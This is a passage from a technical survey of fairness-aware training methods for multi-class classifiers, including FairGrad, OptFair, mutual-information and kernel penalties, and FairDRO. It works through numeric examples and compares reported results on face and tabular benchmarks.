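Exact fairness means that every $F_a$ is zero. Because this is an equality, the multipliers can have either sign, and the update is $\lambda_a \leftarrow \lambda_a + \eta_\lambda F_a$. The overall error is $\sum_a p_a e_a$, so substituting it into the Lagrangian and collecting the terms for each group gives

$$L = \sum_a e_a \Big[\, p_a \Big(1 + \sum_{a'} \lambda_{a'}\Big) - \lambda_a \Big]$$

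The bracket is the group's weight. When all multipliers are zero, it equals the group's share and the method is ordinary training. Other fairness rules use different constants in the bracket, but the step is the same. To update the network, FairGrad multiplies each group's average cross-entropy by its weight.

Groups A, B and C have error rates of 0.15, 0.187 and 0.34, and the overall rate is 0.18. Maheshwari and Perrot use a multiplier rate of 0.01, but a rate of 1 makes the change visible in one update:

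| Group | Weight before | Fairness level | New multiplier | Weight after | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | +0.030 | +0.030 | 0.488 | × 0.81 |
| B | 0.300 | −0.007 | −0.007 | 0.266 | × 0.89 |
| C | 0.100 | −0.160 | −0.160 | 0.246 | × 2.46 |

Each member of group C now counts about three times as much as a member of group A. Group B loses weight even though it does slightly worse than average, because the rule keeps the weights summing to 1 and group C's increase lowers group B's weight more than B's own small disadvantage raises it.

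At the normal rate of 0.01, the same update would raise group C's weight only from 0.100 to 0.1015. FairGrad repeats the update after every batch, using predictions that training has already computed, so the extra time doesn't depend on the size of the network. This makes the method practical for large pretrained models.

Maheshwari and Perrot compared FairGrad with ordinary training and six other methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, FairBatch and adversarial training. They used linear models and small networks, mostly on tasks with two labels. For each method, they kept the fairest model whose validation accuracy was within 3 points of the method's best. No method was best in every comparison, but FairGrad usually had the smallest fairness gaps. Its accuracy was slightly lower, mostly within 2 points of ordinary training and 4 points below it in the worst case. FairGrad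 also narrowed the gaps when they fine-tuned an image network on face photos.

### Why a weight may have to fall below zero

If the errors in the table stayed the same, group A's weight would drop by 0.112 with each update at a rate of 1 and become negative on the sixth. A negative weight means that training lowers the loss by making *more* mistakes on group A. Most reweighting methods don't allow negative weights, but Maheshwari and Perrot prove that exact equality sometimes requires them.

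Suppose the photos of group C are so poor that no model can get its error below 0.30. Model U has error rates of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.30 for groups A, B and C. A model with exactly equal accuracy must have an error of at least 0.30 in every group, say 0.31. Model U has a lower error in all three groups, so training that minimizes a weighted sum of the group errors will select U over the equal-accuracy model, as long as no weight is negative.

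Under their lemma, negative weights are necessary whenever some unfair model has a worst-group error below the error of the most accurate fair model. In the example, equality raises the number of misclassified people per 1,000 from 174 to 310 without benefiting anyone. Maheshwari and Perrot connect their result to levelling down and suggest a tolerance as a partial remedy. The version with a tolerance uses two multipliers per group, one for each direction. On celebrity photos, it stayed within the tolerance, and its accuracy rose as they increased the tolerance.

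A developer who logs the weights can therefore treat a weight below zero as a sign that the loop can no longer help the worst-served group and has started to harm the others.

Negative weights also cause a problem because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a network can lower a negatively weighted loss without limit by becoming more confidently wrong. With two classes, a negative weight on "accept" is equivalent to a positive weight on "reject", and Agarwal and colleagues' relabelling uses this equivalence to avoid the problem. With three classes, a negative weight on "young" means "anything except young", which no single label can express.

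### One number per class

Two methods published in 2026 extend the reduction to many classes by giving each training example one number per class, but they use these numbers differently.

Generalised Exponentiated Gradient (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026, *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*) starts each list with +1 for the true class and −1 for the others. The multipliers then shift the entries. The class with the highest positive entry becomes the training label, and the largest absolute value among the entries becomes the weight. Any classifier that accepts weighted examples can train on the result, and the method returns a mixture as before.

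This step loses information about how the other classes compare. If the list is 0.9, 0.8 and −1.5, the label is class 1 and the weight is 1.5. Class 2 was almost as good as class 1, but the training treats it as no better than class 3. Boubekraoui and colleagues prove that the loop converges if each round's classifier is close to the best one for the full list. With three or more classes, solving the shortened problem doesn't guarantee a classifier that close.

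Their main addition is the Combined Parity constraint, which imposes both demographic parity and equalized odds. These two rules usually conflict, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees are vacuous when the criteria contradict each other. Combined Parity is workable only because of the tolerance, and is a compromise between the two rules.

Boubekraoui and colleagues tested the method on seven tabular data sets with three or more classes, using logistic regression as the base classifier. Each data set has one sensitive attribute with two values, which in one case are types of wine. All three versions (demographic parity, equalized odds and Combined Parity) reduced the gaps between groups on every data set. Accuracy fell slightly on Crime and Obesity, the two data sets with the most classes, and held up on the others.

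In 18 of the 21 combinations of data set and fairness measure, no other method beat the equalized-odds version on both fairness and F1 score. The same was true of the Combined Parity version in 12 combinations and the demographic parity version in 11. It was true of plain logistic regression only on the Crime data set.

DEMV, a simpler method that resamples the training data to balance the cells, was a stronger rival. It did worse than at least one version of the new method in two thirds of the combinations, but it balanced fairness and F1 score better overall than the demographic parity and Combined Parity versions. It was also the best choice when the base classifier was a random forest. Boubekraoui and colleagues suspect that the random forest, which learns in discrete steps, turns the gradual changes in the weights into noise. Their method did better than DEMV with gradient-boosted trees,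 so it might also do well with neural networks, which learn by gradients too, but Boubekraoui and colleagues didn't test any.

### The best fair classifier, and a loss that finds it

Zhang and colleagues first worked out what the most accurate fair classifier looks like, then designed a loss that leads to it. They call the result OptFair. Another version of OptFair adjusts the outputs of a model that is already trained.

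Let $\eta_i(x)$ be the true probability that a person with photo $x$ belongs to class $i$, $p_a(x)$ the probability that they belong to group $a$, and $\omega_a$ the group's share of the population. Under demographic parity, the best classifier predicts the class with the highest score

$$\beta_i(x) = \eta_i(x) + \sum_a \lambda_{i,a}\left(1 - \frac{p_a(x)}{\omega_a}\right)$$

Without the sum, this is the usual rule of picking the most probable class. The sum adjusts each class's score according to how probable each group is given the photo.

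Suppose the model predicts class 1 too often for group C, and only the multiplier for that gap is above zero, at 0.02. One person has class probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and a 60% chance of belonging to group C, which makes up 10% of the data. The adjustment to class 1 is 0.02 × (1 − 0.60/0.10) = −0.10, so the score for class 1 drops to 0.30 and the prediction becomes class 2. A second person has the same class probabilities but a 1% chance of belonging to group C. Their score for class 1 rises to 0.418, so their prediction remains class 1.

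Even for an attribute-blind model like this one, the most accurate way to satisfy demographic parity is to treat people differently according to how likely they are to belong to each group. The constraint therefore brings back the differential treatment that a developer may have chosen an attribute-blind model to avoid.

Computing the scores directly would require good estimates of both sets of probabilities. The training version of OptFair avoids this by changing the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy uses only the probability of the true class. OptFair adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes, with weights that depend on the example's true class $y$ and group $a$:

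$$\ell = -\sum_i M'_{y,i}(a) \, \log p_i$$

For the multiplier in the example, the weights are:

| Training example | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy, true class 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OptFair, group A, true class 2 | 0.22 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| OptFair, group C, true class 2 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| OptFair, group C, true class 1 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Before the last step of the calculation, the weight on class 1 for a member of group C in class 2 was −0.18. OptFair adds the same constant, here 0.2, to every weight in the list, which makes them all positive without changing which class ranks highest. Because it keeps the whole list, it also avoids the single-label problem. However, the network's outputs no longer estimate the true class probabilities, which matters if anyone uses them as confidence scores.

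Zhang and colleagues prove that a network that minimises this loss predicts the same class as the score $\beta$. The loop takes some gradient steps on the loss, measures the gaps, and adds each gap times the rate to its multiplier. It then shrinks every multiplier towards zero by the rate times the tolerance. With a rate of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.02, a gap of 0.10 raises a multiplier from 0 to 0.010, and the shrinking step reduces it to 0.008. A gap of 0.01 raises a multiplier from 0 to 0.001, and the shrinking step returns it to 0, as it does for any gap within the tolerance.

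The OptFair experiments use Adult and three tasks with more classes. ENEM contains Brazilian exam results in five bands, ACSIncome has five income bands and five racial groups, and a celebrity photo task has four classes made by combining "smiling" with "big nose". The competing training-time methods were adversarial training, FairBatch, a penalty on the difference between the groups' predictions, and Yang and colleagues' earlier extension of the reduction. Across a range of tolerances, OptFair was generally more accurate at a given fairness gap and easier to control. In a few cases, such as equalized odds on Adult, fairness training raised accuracy.

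### When the loop doesn't settle

Convergence proofs for these loops apply to the average of all the models produced during training, and the last model can be much worse than that average. Suppose the network can reach only two solutions. In class 3, model P recognises 80% of group A and 50% of group C, while model Q recognises 70% of group A and 90% of group C. Under P, group C's multiplier rises until training switches to Q. Group C is then ahead, so the multipliers move the other way until training switches back to P. This cycle repeats, and the final gap is either 30 points or 20 points, depending on when the developer stops training.

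A mixture that uses P for 40% of people and Q for the rest recognises 74% of each group. This is why so many of the methods return mixtures. But a mixture can give the same photo different labels on different days, which is hard to defend to the person photographed. It also requires storing and maintaining several networks.

OptFair's alternative is to fix the multipliers at their average over the whole run and train one more model with them. Zhang and colleagues compared this single model with the mixture under demographic parity, with a tolerance of 0.001:

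| Data set | Mixture: accuracy | Mixture: gap | Single model: accuracy | Single model: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (2 classes) | 82.8% | 0.005 | 82.7% | 0.004 |
| ENEM (5 classes) | 29.6% | 0.019 | 29.5% | 0.029 |
| ACSIncome (5 classes) | 47.0% | 0.026 | 47.1% | 0.033 |

With two classes, the single model is as good as the mixture. With five, its gaps are about 50% larger on ENEM and 25% larger on ACSIncome, though still only about 3 points. The accuracy on ENEM needs closer examination, since random guessing among five bands would be right 20% of the time.

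All of these gaps are several times the tolerance, and some are more than 20 times as large. One possible reason is the cap on the multipliers. Without a cap, a limit that no model can meet would keep raising its multiplier until the accuracy term hardly counted. FairGrad's update has no cap, and Maheshwari and Perrot acknowledge that a fair solution may not exist. OptFair caps the sum of the multipliers at 10. According to Zhang and colleagues' error bound, a cap of $B$ can leave gaps that exceed the tolerance by $1/B$ or slightly more. With a cap of 10, the excess could be about 10 percentage points, even with unlimited data. The measured gaps are much smaller, but a developer who sets a tolerance of 0.001 shouldn't expect the trained model to meet it.

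### Too few people to measure

The accuracy of FairGrad's multipliers depends on measurements taken from one batch at a time. In the running example, a batch of 64 has about six people from group C, and the standard error of the group's error rate is 19 percentage points. Equal recall requires measuring group C's recall in class 3, but a batch has an average of 1.3 people from group C in that class, and 27% of batches have none.

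Maheshwari and Perrot tested a linear model on celebrity photos with equalized odds, using batches of 8 to 2,048, and the fairness gaps stayed small at every batch size. With batches of 16, the average gap was 0.009 and accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 0.050 and 85.3% for ordinary training. They still recommend large batches because the results vary a little less between runs. Small batches probably work here because each update to a multiplier is tiny, so the multiplier sums hundreds of noisy measurements and most of the noise cancels.

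But that test had only four cells. With 28 classes and 10 groups there are 280 cells, so a batch of 64 leaves most cells empty. Keeping a running average of the measurements over many batches helps, but the multipliers then react later, which makes oscillation more likely.

Even exact measurements on the training data can mislead because of fairness overfitting. Cotter and colleagues propose updating the network on the training set and the multipliers on a separate validation set. How well the constraints carry over to new data then depends mainly on the size of the validation set and the number of multipliers, and hardly at all on the size of the network. In their experiments, this worked even with simplified algorithms that their proofs don't cover. It helps less with the smallest cells. If the validation set has only four members of group C in class 3, their measured recall can only be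 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so the multiplier will jump when the prediction for one person changes.

The number of constraints affects some training loops more than others. In the proof for Generalised Exponentiated Gradient, the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so going from 36 constraints (equalized odds with three classes and four groups) to 7,840 (28 classes and 10 groups) a little more than doubles it. In the proof for OptFair, which updates its multipliers by plain addition, the number of rounds is proportional to the number of constraints, so the same change multiplies it by 218. These are worst cases, but they suggest that the exponential update rule is safer when there are many constraints.

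More rounds can't make up for having too few people in a group, and OptFair's error bound shows how small groups weaken the fairness guarantee. The extra classification error shrinks as the whole data set grows. The amount by which a gap can exceed its tolerance on new data is a sum with one term per group, each roughly proportional to one over the square root of that group's size. Group C's term is about 2.4 times as large as group A's, and halving it would take four times as many members of group C. Because the terms add up, one tiny group loosens the guarantee for every constraint, including those that concern only the large groups. For equal recall and equalized odds, the sum is also multiplied by a factor that grows as the smallest cell shrinks. Every term also grows with the model's flexibility, and for a large network this can outweigh the size of any group, so that the bound guarantees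 nothing.

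## Adding a penalty for group differences to the loss

A penalty method skips the search for multipliers. The developer chooses a term that grows with the difference between groups, adds it to the ordinary loss with a fixed strength $\lambda$, and trains the network once:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{average cross-entropy} + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}$$

Adding a penalty for group differences to the loss takes only a few extra lines in an existing fine-tuning script. The difficulty is finding a penalty that the network can learn from and that still measures the gap the developer cares about.

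### Why the gap itself can't be the penalty

In the running example, the model correctly classifies 10 of the 20 members of group C in class 3. Suppose it gives one of the other ten people probabilities of 0.26, 0.38 and 0.36 for the three classes. An update that raises class 3 from 0.36 to 0.365 doesn't change the prediction, because class 2 still has the highest probability. Recall stays at 0.50 until class 3 overtakes class 2, and then it jumps to 0.55. Recall is flat between such jumps, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

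The usual fix is a smooth substitute, which averages the model's probabilities instead of counting its predictions. The average moves with every update, but it can be far from the real gap. Take ten people from each group who truly belong to class 3:

| Group | Probability the model gives class 3 | Average probability | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 for eight people, 0.05 for two | 0.45 | 0.80 |
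| C | 0.80 for five people, 0.10 for five | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The average probabilities match, so a penalty on their difference is zero even though recall differs by 30 points. The penalty can also be positive when recall is equal. If the model gives class 3 a probability of 0.9 for everyone in group A and 0.6 for everyone in group C, recall is perfect in both groups but the penalty is 0.3. The network can then reduce its loss by lowering its probabilities for group A, which doesn't improve recall for either group.

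*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls this discrepancy the surrogate-fairness gap and traces much of it to people far from the decision boundary. An older penalty, based on covariance, compares the groups' average signed distance from the boundary. Suppose nine members of one group lie at −1 and the tenth at +9, while another group has five members at −1 and five at +1. Both averages are zero, so the penalty is zero, yet the model accepts 10% of one group and 50% of the other. The covariance penalty remains attractive because it is convex, as *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) points out, which makes it easy to minimise for a linear model.

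Yao and colleagues recommend an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, so that no single person can count for more than 1. They prove a limit on the real gap for this curve, but only for two classes and two groups. A steeper curve tracks the real gap more closely but gives the network a weaker training signal. With the curve SAFER uses, someone with a probability of 0.9 has about 1/750 as much influence on the update as someone at 0.5.

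### Penalising what the prediction reveals about the group

Matching averages one class at a time becomes unwieldy with many classes and groups. A dependence penalty replaces all those comparisons with a single number, which is zero only when the prediction reveals nothing about a person's group. MIFair, which Monnier and colleagues published in April 2026, uses mutual information:

$$I = \sum_{a}\sum_{k} P(a,k)\,\ln\frac{P(a,k)}{P(a)\,P(k)}$$

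Here $P(a,k)$ is the share of people who belong to group $a$ and receive class $k$, and $P(a)$ and $P(k)$ are the overall shares of the group and the class. To make the formula smooth, MIFair estimates $P(a,k)$ by summing the predicted probabilities of class $k$ for the batch's members of group $a$ and dividing by the batch size.

The mutual information is 0.022 in the earlier age example, where the rates are 30%, 45% and 25% in one group and 50%, 35% and 15% in another of the same size. Closing only the gap in "young" lowers it to 0.009, so the penalty still pushes the model to close the gaps in the other classes.

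For equalized odds, the developer computes the same quantity separately for the people in each true class and adds up the results. The same formula works for several sensitive attributes, because $a$ can stand for a combination of their values.

Chance differences between groups within a batch can inflate the penalty. If the model treated the two groups identically and was nearly certain of every prediction, a batch of 64 would still show an average mutual information of about 0.016 by chance, close to the real 0.022. With 28 classes and 10 groups, chance would produce 0.022 even in a batch of about 5,500. Less certain predictions reduce this noise, but Monnier and colleagues still warn that each batch must be large and include people from every group.

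Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, solve the batch problem for a close relative of mutual information:

$$D = \sum_{a}\sum_{k} \frac{P(a,k)^2}{P(a)\,P(k)} - 1$$

In the age example, $D$ is 0.044. Computing $D$ from a batch gives a biased estimate because the formula squares and divides noisy averages. Lowy and colleagues prove that $D$ equals the maximum of another expression over all tables $W$ with one entry for each class and group. For any fixed $W$, that expression is a plain average over people, so a batch of any size gives an unbiased estimate of it. Their method, FERMI, alternates between changing the network to lower the total loss and changing $W$ to raise the penalty. With 28 classes and 10 groups, $W$ has only 280 entries. They prove that FERMI converges even with one example per batch, and in their experiments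 its advantage over other penalties was largest with small batches and many groups.

Rényi correlation is the highest correlation between predictions and groups that can be reached by assigning a number to each predicted class and each group. In the age example it is 0.21, the square root of $D$. With more than two classes and groups, it reflects only the strongest pattern of dependence, while $D$ adds up all of them. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) uses Rényi correlation as a penalty and handles several attributes by combining them into one. But Jung and colleagues found the version for more than two groups hard to apply to small batches because its estimate is biased, and they used the penalty only for tasks with two groups.

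### Comparing people in pairs

Kernel penalties use the network's outputs or internal features rather than class rates. A kernel scores the similarity of two people, giving 1 when their features are identical and falling towards 0 as their features differ more. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes the average similarity within each of two groups, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity across the groups. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether people with similar features also tend to share a group.

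Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, published in December 2025, combine the same three averages through logarithms:

$$D_{CS} = \ln s_{11} + \ln s_{22} - 2\ln s_{12}$$

where $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ are the average similarities within the two groups and $s_{12}$ is the average across them. With values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the squared MMD is 0.5 and the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is 0.81. If all three similarities halve, the squared MMD halves too, but the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty stays the same. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes it steadier when one group's features are more spread out than another's. All these penalties compare every pair in a batch, or 65,536 pairs for a batch of 256.

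| Penalty | Classes and groups | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Two classes | Distant points distort it |
| Rényi correlation | Many of both in theory | Biased in small batches with more than two groups |
| Mutual information (MIFair) | Many of both | Every batch needs people from every group |
| FERMI | Many of both | Requires training an extra table |
| MMD and HSIC | Many of both | Sensitive to the strength and the kernel |
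| Cauchy-Schwarz | Many groups, but experiments on two classes only | Sensitive to the strength and the kernel |

### How the penalties perform

Liu and colleagues compared most of these families on the Adult income data, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a small neural network. Gaps are in percentage points:

| Training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
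| Ordinary | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in average probability | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Rényi correlation | 80.1% | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Adversarial training | 81.6% | 16.3 | 14.2 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Several penalties that nearly achieved demographic parity made equal opportunity worse than ordinary training did. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty did well on both. But because 31% of men and only 11% of women in this data set have high incomes, a model that does well on both must wrongly label low-earning women as high earners more often than it does low-earning men.

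The result on combinations of groups is less encouraging. When Liu and colleagues split the Adult data by both sex and race, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty left the smallest demographic parity gap among the four groups, but it was still 24.1 points, compared with 25.5 to 26.8 for three other penalties. On celebrity photos, the penalty reduced the gap between women and men in predictions of "attractive" from 51.7 points to 1.0, but accuracy fell from 78.1% to 65.1%.

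MIFair has the more relevant tests for problems with many classes. Monnier and colleagues trained an image network to classify hair as blond, brown or black, with four groups formed by sex and whether annotators had marked the person as "chubby". At the highest penalty strength, mutual information fell by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%. They also tested the Adult dataset, with eight groups based on sex, race and relationship status. At a strength of about 0.16 or more, the rates of predicting a high income differed by at most 20 percentage points between any two groups, which is a loose standard, although many auditors accept it.

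Equal opportunity was harder to achieve and needed a penalty strength of about 13. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, which left little data for computing the penalty on the smaller groups, and it worked less well for the non-White ones. When Monnier and colleagues penalised differences in overall accuracy instead, some equal opportunity gaps grew, so the penalty has to match the fairness rule the developer has chosen.

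In another test with 20 groups, MIFair reduced the average distance between a group's predicted rate and the overall rate from 5.5 points to about 1. Accuracy dropped from 84.6% to 78.8%, a few points above the 75% that a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. A rival penalty reduced the distance to 0.4 points, but its accuracy was 60.2%.

### Adversaries and teachers

Adversarial training also penalises dependence, measured by how well a discriminator predicts the group. One discriminator with an output per group can cover many groups, as long as they don't overlap. However, the model and the discriminator must stay in balance, and training can go badly wrong when they don't. In Liu and colleagues' results, the demographic parity gap had a standard deviation of 7.5 points across runs and was no smaller on average than with ordinary training.

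Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate an already trained one, the teacher. In the version Jung, Lee and colleagues proposed in 2021, an MMD penalty pulls the student's features for each group within a class towards the teacher's features for the whole class. The student thus learns useful features from the teacher while the differences between groups shrink. This can raise accuracy, but it requires training two networks, and in the later FairDRO experiments it was competitive on faces but not on text.

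### FairDRO: a penalty that turns into weights

FairDRO (Jung et al., 2023) penalises the classwise accuracy gap without a smooth substitute. Class 2 of the running example illustrates both steps of the derivation. Its error rates are 0.10 for group A, 0.14 for group B and 0.30 for group C, so the gap is 0.20.

**The gap and the spread.** The variance of the groups' error rates depends only on the differences between pairs of groups. If all those differences are zero, so is the variance, and if the variance is small, no difference can be large. For $G$ groups, Jung and colleagues prove that

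$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}} \;\le\; \text{gap} \;\le\; G\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}}$$

In class 2, the average error is 0.18 and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.086. By the formula, the gap is between 0.12 and 0.37. Reducing the standard deviation to zero in every class therefore also reduces the classwise accuracy gap to zero.

**The spread and the weights.** Suppose each group's error gets a weight $q_a$, the weights add up to 1, and a number $\rho$, called the radius, limits how far they can move from equal weights:

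$$G\sum_a \left(q_a - \tfrac{1}{G}\right)^2 \le \rho$$

Among all the weights that satisfy this limit, the ones that make the weighted error as large as possible give

$$\max_q \sum_a q_a e_a = \bar{e} + \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}}$$

where $e_a$ is a group's error and $\bar{e}$ is the average of the groups' errors. The right-hand side is the average error plus a penalty on the spread. A network that minimises the weighted error under these worst-case weights is therefore minimising the penalised loss, and it needs only a reweighted version of ordinary training. The technique comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst mix of data it might meet.

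The weights have an exact formula:

$$q_a = \frac{1}{G} + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{G}}\cdot\frac{e_a-\bar{e}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (e_b-\bar{e})^2}}$$

Each group starts with an equal share, then gains or loses weight in proportion to how far its error is from the average.

| Group | Error in class 2 | Distance from average | Weight at radius 1 | Weight at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
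| B | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.30 | +0.12 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

At radius 1, the weighted error is 0.266, which is the average error (0.18) plus the standard deviation (0.086). Group A's weight reaches zero at a radius of about 1.17. At larger radii the weight is negative, so training raises group A's error. Maheshwari and Perrot showed that this can be unavoidable if the groups must be exactly equal.

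These weights apply to each group's average loss, so the difference in group size makes the gap between individual members' weights much larger. At radius 1, each of the 30 members of group C in class 2 counts about 320 times as much as each of the 300 members of group A, which makes fairness overfitting more likely.

The formula's weights also don't depend on the size of the gap. If the errors were 0.172, 0.176 and 0.192, a gap of 2 points instead of 20, the weights would be the same. Such a small gap could be due to chance, and FairDRO has no threshold like SAFER's to screen it out.

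### The training loop and the ablation

FairDRO's loop combines real counts with a smooth loss:

1. Fill each batch with equal numbers of examples from every cell.
2. Update the network on the cross-entropy, multiplied by the current weights and averaged over classes.
3. After each pass through the data, measure every cell's actual error rate on the training set and compute new weights from the formula.
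4. Blend the new weights with the old ones. The new weights count fully at first, count half by the midpoint of training, and have almost no effect at the end.

The blending keeps the weights from swinging back and forth as the errors change. On Adult, it reduced the classwise accuracy gap from 5.8 points to 2.0, though accuracy also fell from 81.6% to 79.2%. The link with the classwise accuracy gap is exact only if the network minimises actual errors, but in practice it minimises cross-entropy, as in the other training loops.

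FairDRO computes weights separately for each class because a single set for all cells would also give more weight to classes that are hard for every group, whether or not they are unfair. In the running example, one set of weights at radius 1 for all nine cells would give class 3 about 59% of the total weight and class 2 only 13%, even though class 2 has a gap of 20 points. Most of this difference in weight arises because every group does worse in class 3 than in class 2. Separate weights give each class a third of the total and move weight only between groups within a class.

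Jung and colleagues tested these choices with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time. The table gives the classwise accuracy gap, in points, for the fairest model that kept at least 95% of ordinary accuracy. Every cell counts equally towards accuracy.

| Version | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace (3 classes, 4 groups) | CivilComments (2 classes, 5 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
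| Ordinary training | 6.8 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| Direct penalty on the largest cross-entropy difference | 4.9 | 8.6 | 17.6 | 9.8 |
| Direct penalty on the spread of cross-entropy | 4.6 | 9.7 | 12.3 | Did not converge |
| One set of weights for all cells | 1.6 | 6.3 | 20.8 | 8.9 |
| FairDRO with no negative weights | 5.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| FairDRO | 2.0 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 7.1 |

Separate weights helped most clearly on UTKFace, the only task with more than two classes, where a single set of weights left a larger gap than ordinary training did. On Adult, the single set did slightly better. Reweighting beat the direct penalties on cross-entropy in most cases, probably because a group's cross-entropy can change a great deal, even from one badly wrong prediction, without any change in its errors. The exception is the spread penalty on UTKFace, which had the smallest gap but an accuracy of 77.3%,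 compared with 79.5% for FairDRO.

Negative weights made a large difference only on Adult, where they also did the clearest harm. Accuracy in the worst cell was 76.9% with ordinary training, 77.4% with FairDRO limited to weights of zero or more, and 75.6% with the full method. The full method thus had the smallest gap but the lowest worst-cell accuracy, which is an example of levelling down. Each figure averages four runs, and some differences, such as 13.8 versus 14.3 on UTKFace, are smaller than the variation between runs.

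### Setting the strength

Every method in this section has a parameter that sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy, such as $\lambda$ for the penalties and the radius for FairDRO. At zero, FairDRO trains with equal weight on every cell, and the other methods reduce to ordinary training. Higher values usually narrow the gap and lower accuracy, but a good value for one task is little help in choosing one for another. MIFair needed a value about 80 times higher for equal opportunity than for demographic parity on the same data. In FairDRO, a radius of 1 limits a group's weight to 2.4 times an equal share with three groups, but 4 times with ten.

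The useful range of penalty strengths can also be narrow. On Adult, raising the strength of the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the demographic parity gap from 6.7 points to 2.8, but raising it to 0.1 made fairness worse. Jung and colleagues searched radii from 0.01 to 100, and strengths from 0.01 to 10,000 for the MMD and HSIC penalties.

A bad setting often looks like a success if the developer checks only the gaps between groups. Liu and colleagues varied the width of the kernel, which sets how close two people must be to count as similar. At the two smallest widths, the equal opportunity gap fell to 1.5 points or less, but accuracy was 24.8%, about what a model would get by labelling everyone a high earner. The model still ranked people well, so its scores had probably all shifted to one side of the decision threshold. Another experiment in the same paper reports 84.7%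 accuracy for what appears to be the same kernel and width, so it is unclear at what width accuracy starts to collapse.

The developer can catch most of these problems by tracking the penalty, the real gaps and the recall of every cell, on held-out data as well as on the training data:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The penalty is near zero but the real gap is large | The smooth substitute doesn't track the gap |
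| The gap is small on training data and large on held-out data | Fairness overfitting |
| All gaps are small and the model rarely predicts some classes | The strength is too high |
| The gap shrinks but no group's recall improves | Levelling down |
| The loss explodes or the group weights keep swinging | The strength is too high, or the weights change too fast |

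## What happens when image classifiers are trained this way

Most tests of these methods on images use photos of faces, because large public collections label each photo with traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. In those tests, the methods usually narrow the gaps between groups but lower accuracy by a few points. Other experiments, on face recognition and chest X-rays, show that a network can look fair on its training images yet perform no more equally on images of new people than before.

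### Sorting faces by age

Maheshwari and Perrot fine-tuned ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the UTKFace photos using FairGrad, which reweights groups after every batch. Ethnicity was the sensitive attribute. They ran each version five times and compared FairGrad only with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Task | Fairness rule | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FairGrad | Gap, ordinary | Gap, FairGrad |
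|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (several classes) | Equalized odds | 68.7% | 64.9% | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| Sex (two classes) | Demographic parity | 86.9% | 84.0% | 0.045 | 0.011 |

For age, FairGrad reduced the gap by about 40% and accuracy by 3.8 points. These gaps look small partly because of how Maheshwari and Perrot measure them. For equalized odds, they average the distance between each cell's recall and the recall for its whole class over all cells. The running example with groups A, B and C scores 0.076 by that measure, although its classwise accuracy gap is 0.20.

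Jung and colleagues ran a larger comparison to test FairDRO, the method that turns a penalty on recall gaps into group weights. They sorted UTKFace into three age classes (under 20, 20 to 40, and over 40) and four ethnic groups (White, Black, Asian and Indian), and trained ResNet18 four times with each method. The twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, or cells, ranged from 336 photos of Black people under 20 to 4,294 of White people over 40. Every method, including ordinary training, started from a loss that counts all the cells equally. The table gives the gaps in points for the fairest model that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of ordinary training.

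| Method | Accuracy | Classwise accuracy gap | Gap over every kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.8% | 19.4 | 13.8 |
| Count-based weights | 79.3% | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Label bias correction | 75.6% | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| FairBatch | 78.0% | 15.9 | 12.4 |
| HSIC penalty | 77.4% | 17.6 | 12.8 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 78.7% | 16.4 | 11.9 |
| Distillation | 81.8% | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| FairDRO | 79.5% | 14.3 | 11.1 |

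The other reweighting methods reduced the classwise gap by 1.5 to 3.5 points, and FairDRO reduced it by 5.2. The last column averages the largest group difference over all nine pairs of true and predicted class, as full equalized odds requires. On that measure, FairDRO, distillation and plain count-based weights differ by at most 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. FairDRO's lead is therefore specific to recall, the quantity it targets.

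The Lagrange multiplier method, from later work by Cotter and colleagues, does reasonably well in the table only because the selection rule picks its best setting. Across the range of settings, it was much less accurate than the other methods. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding any solution that meets the constraints.

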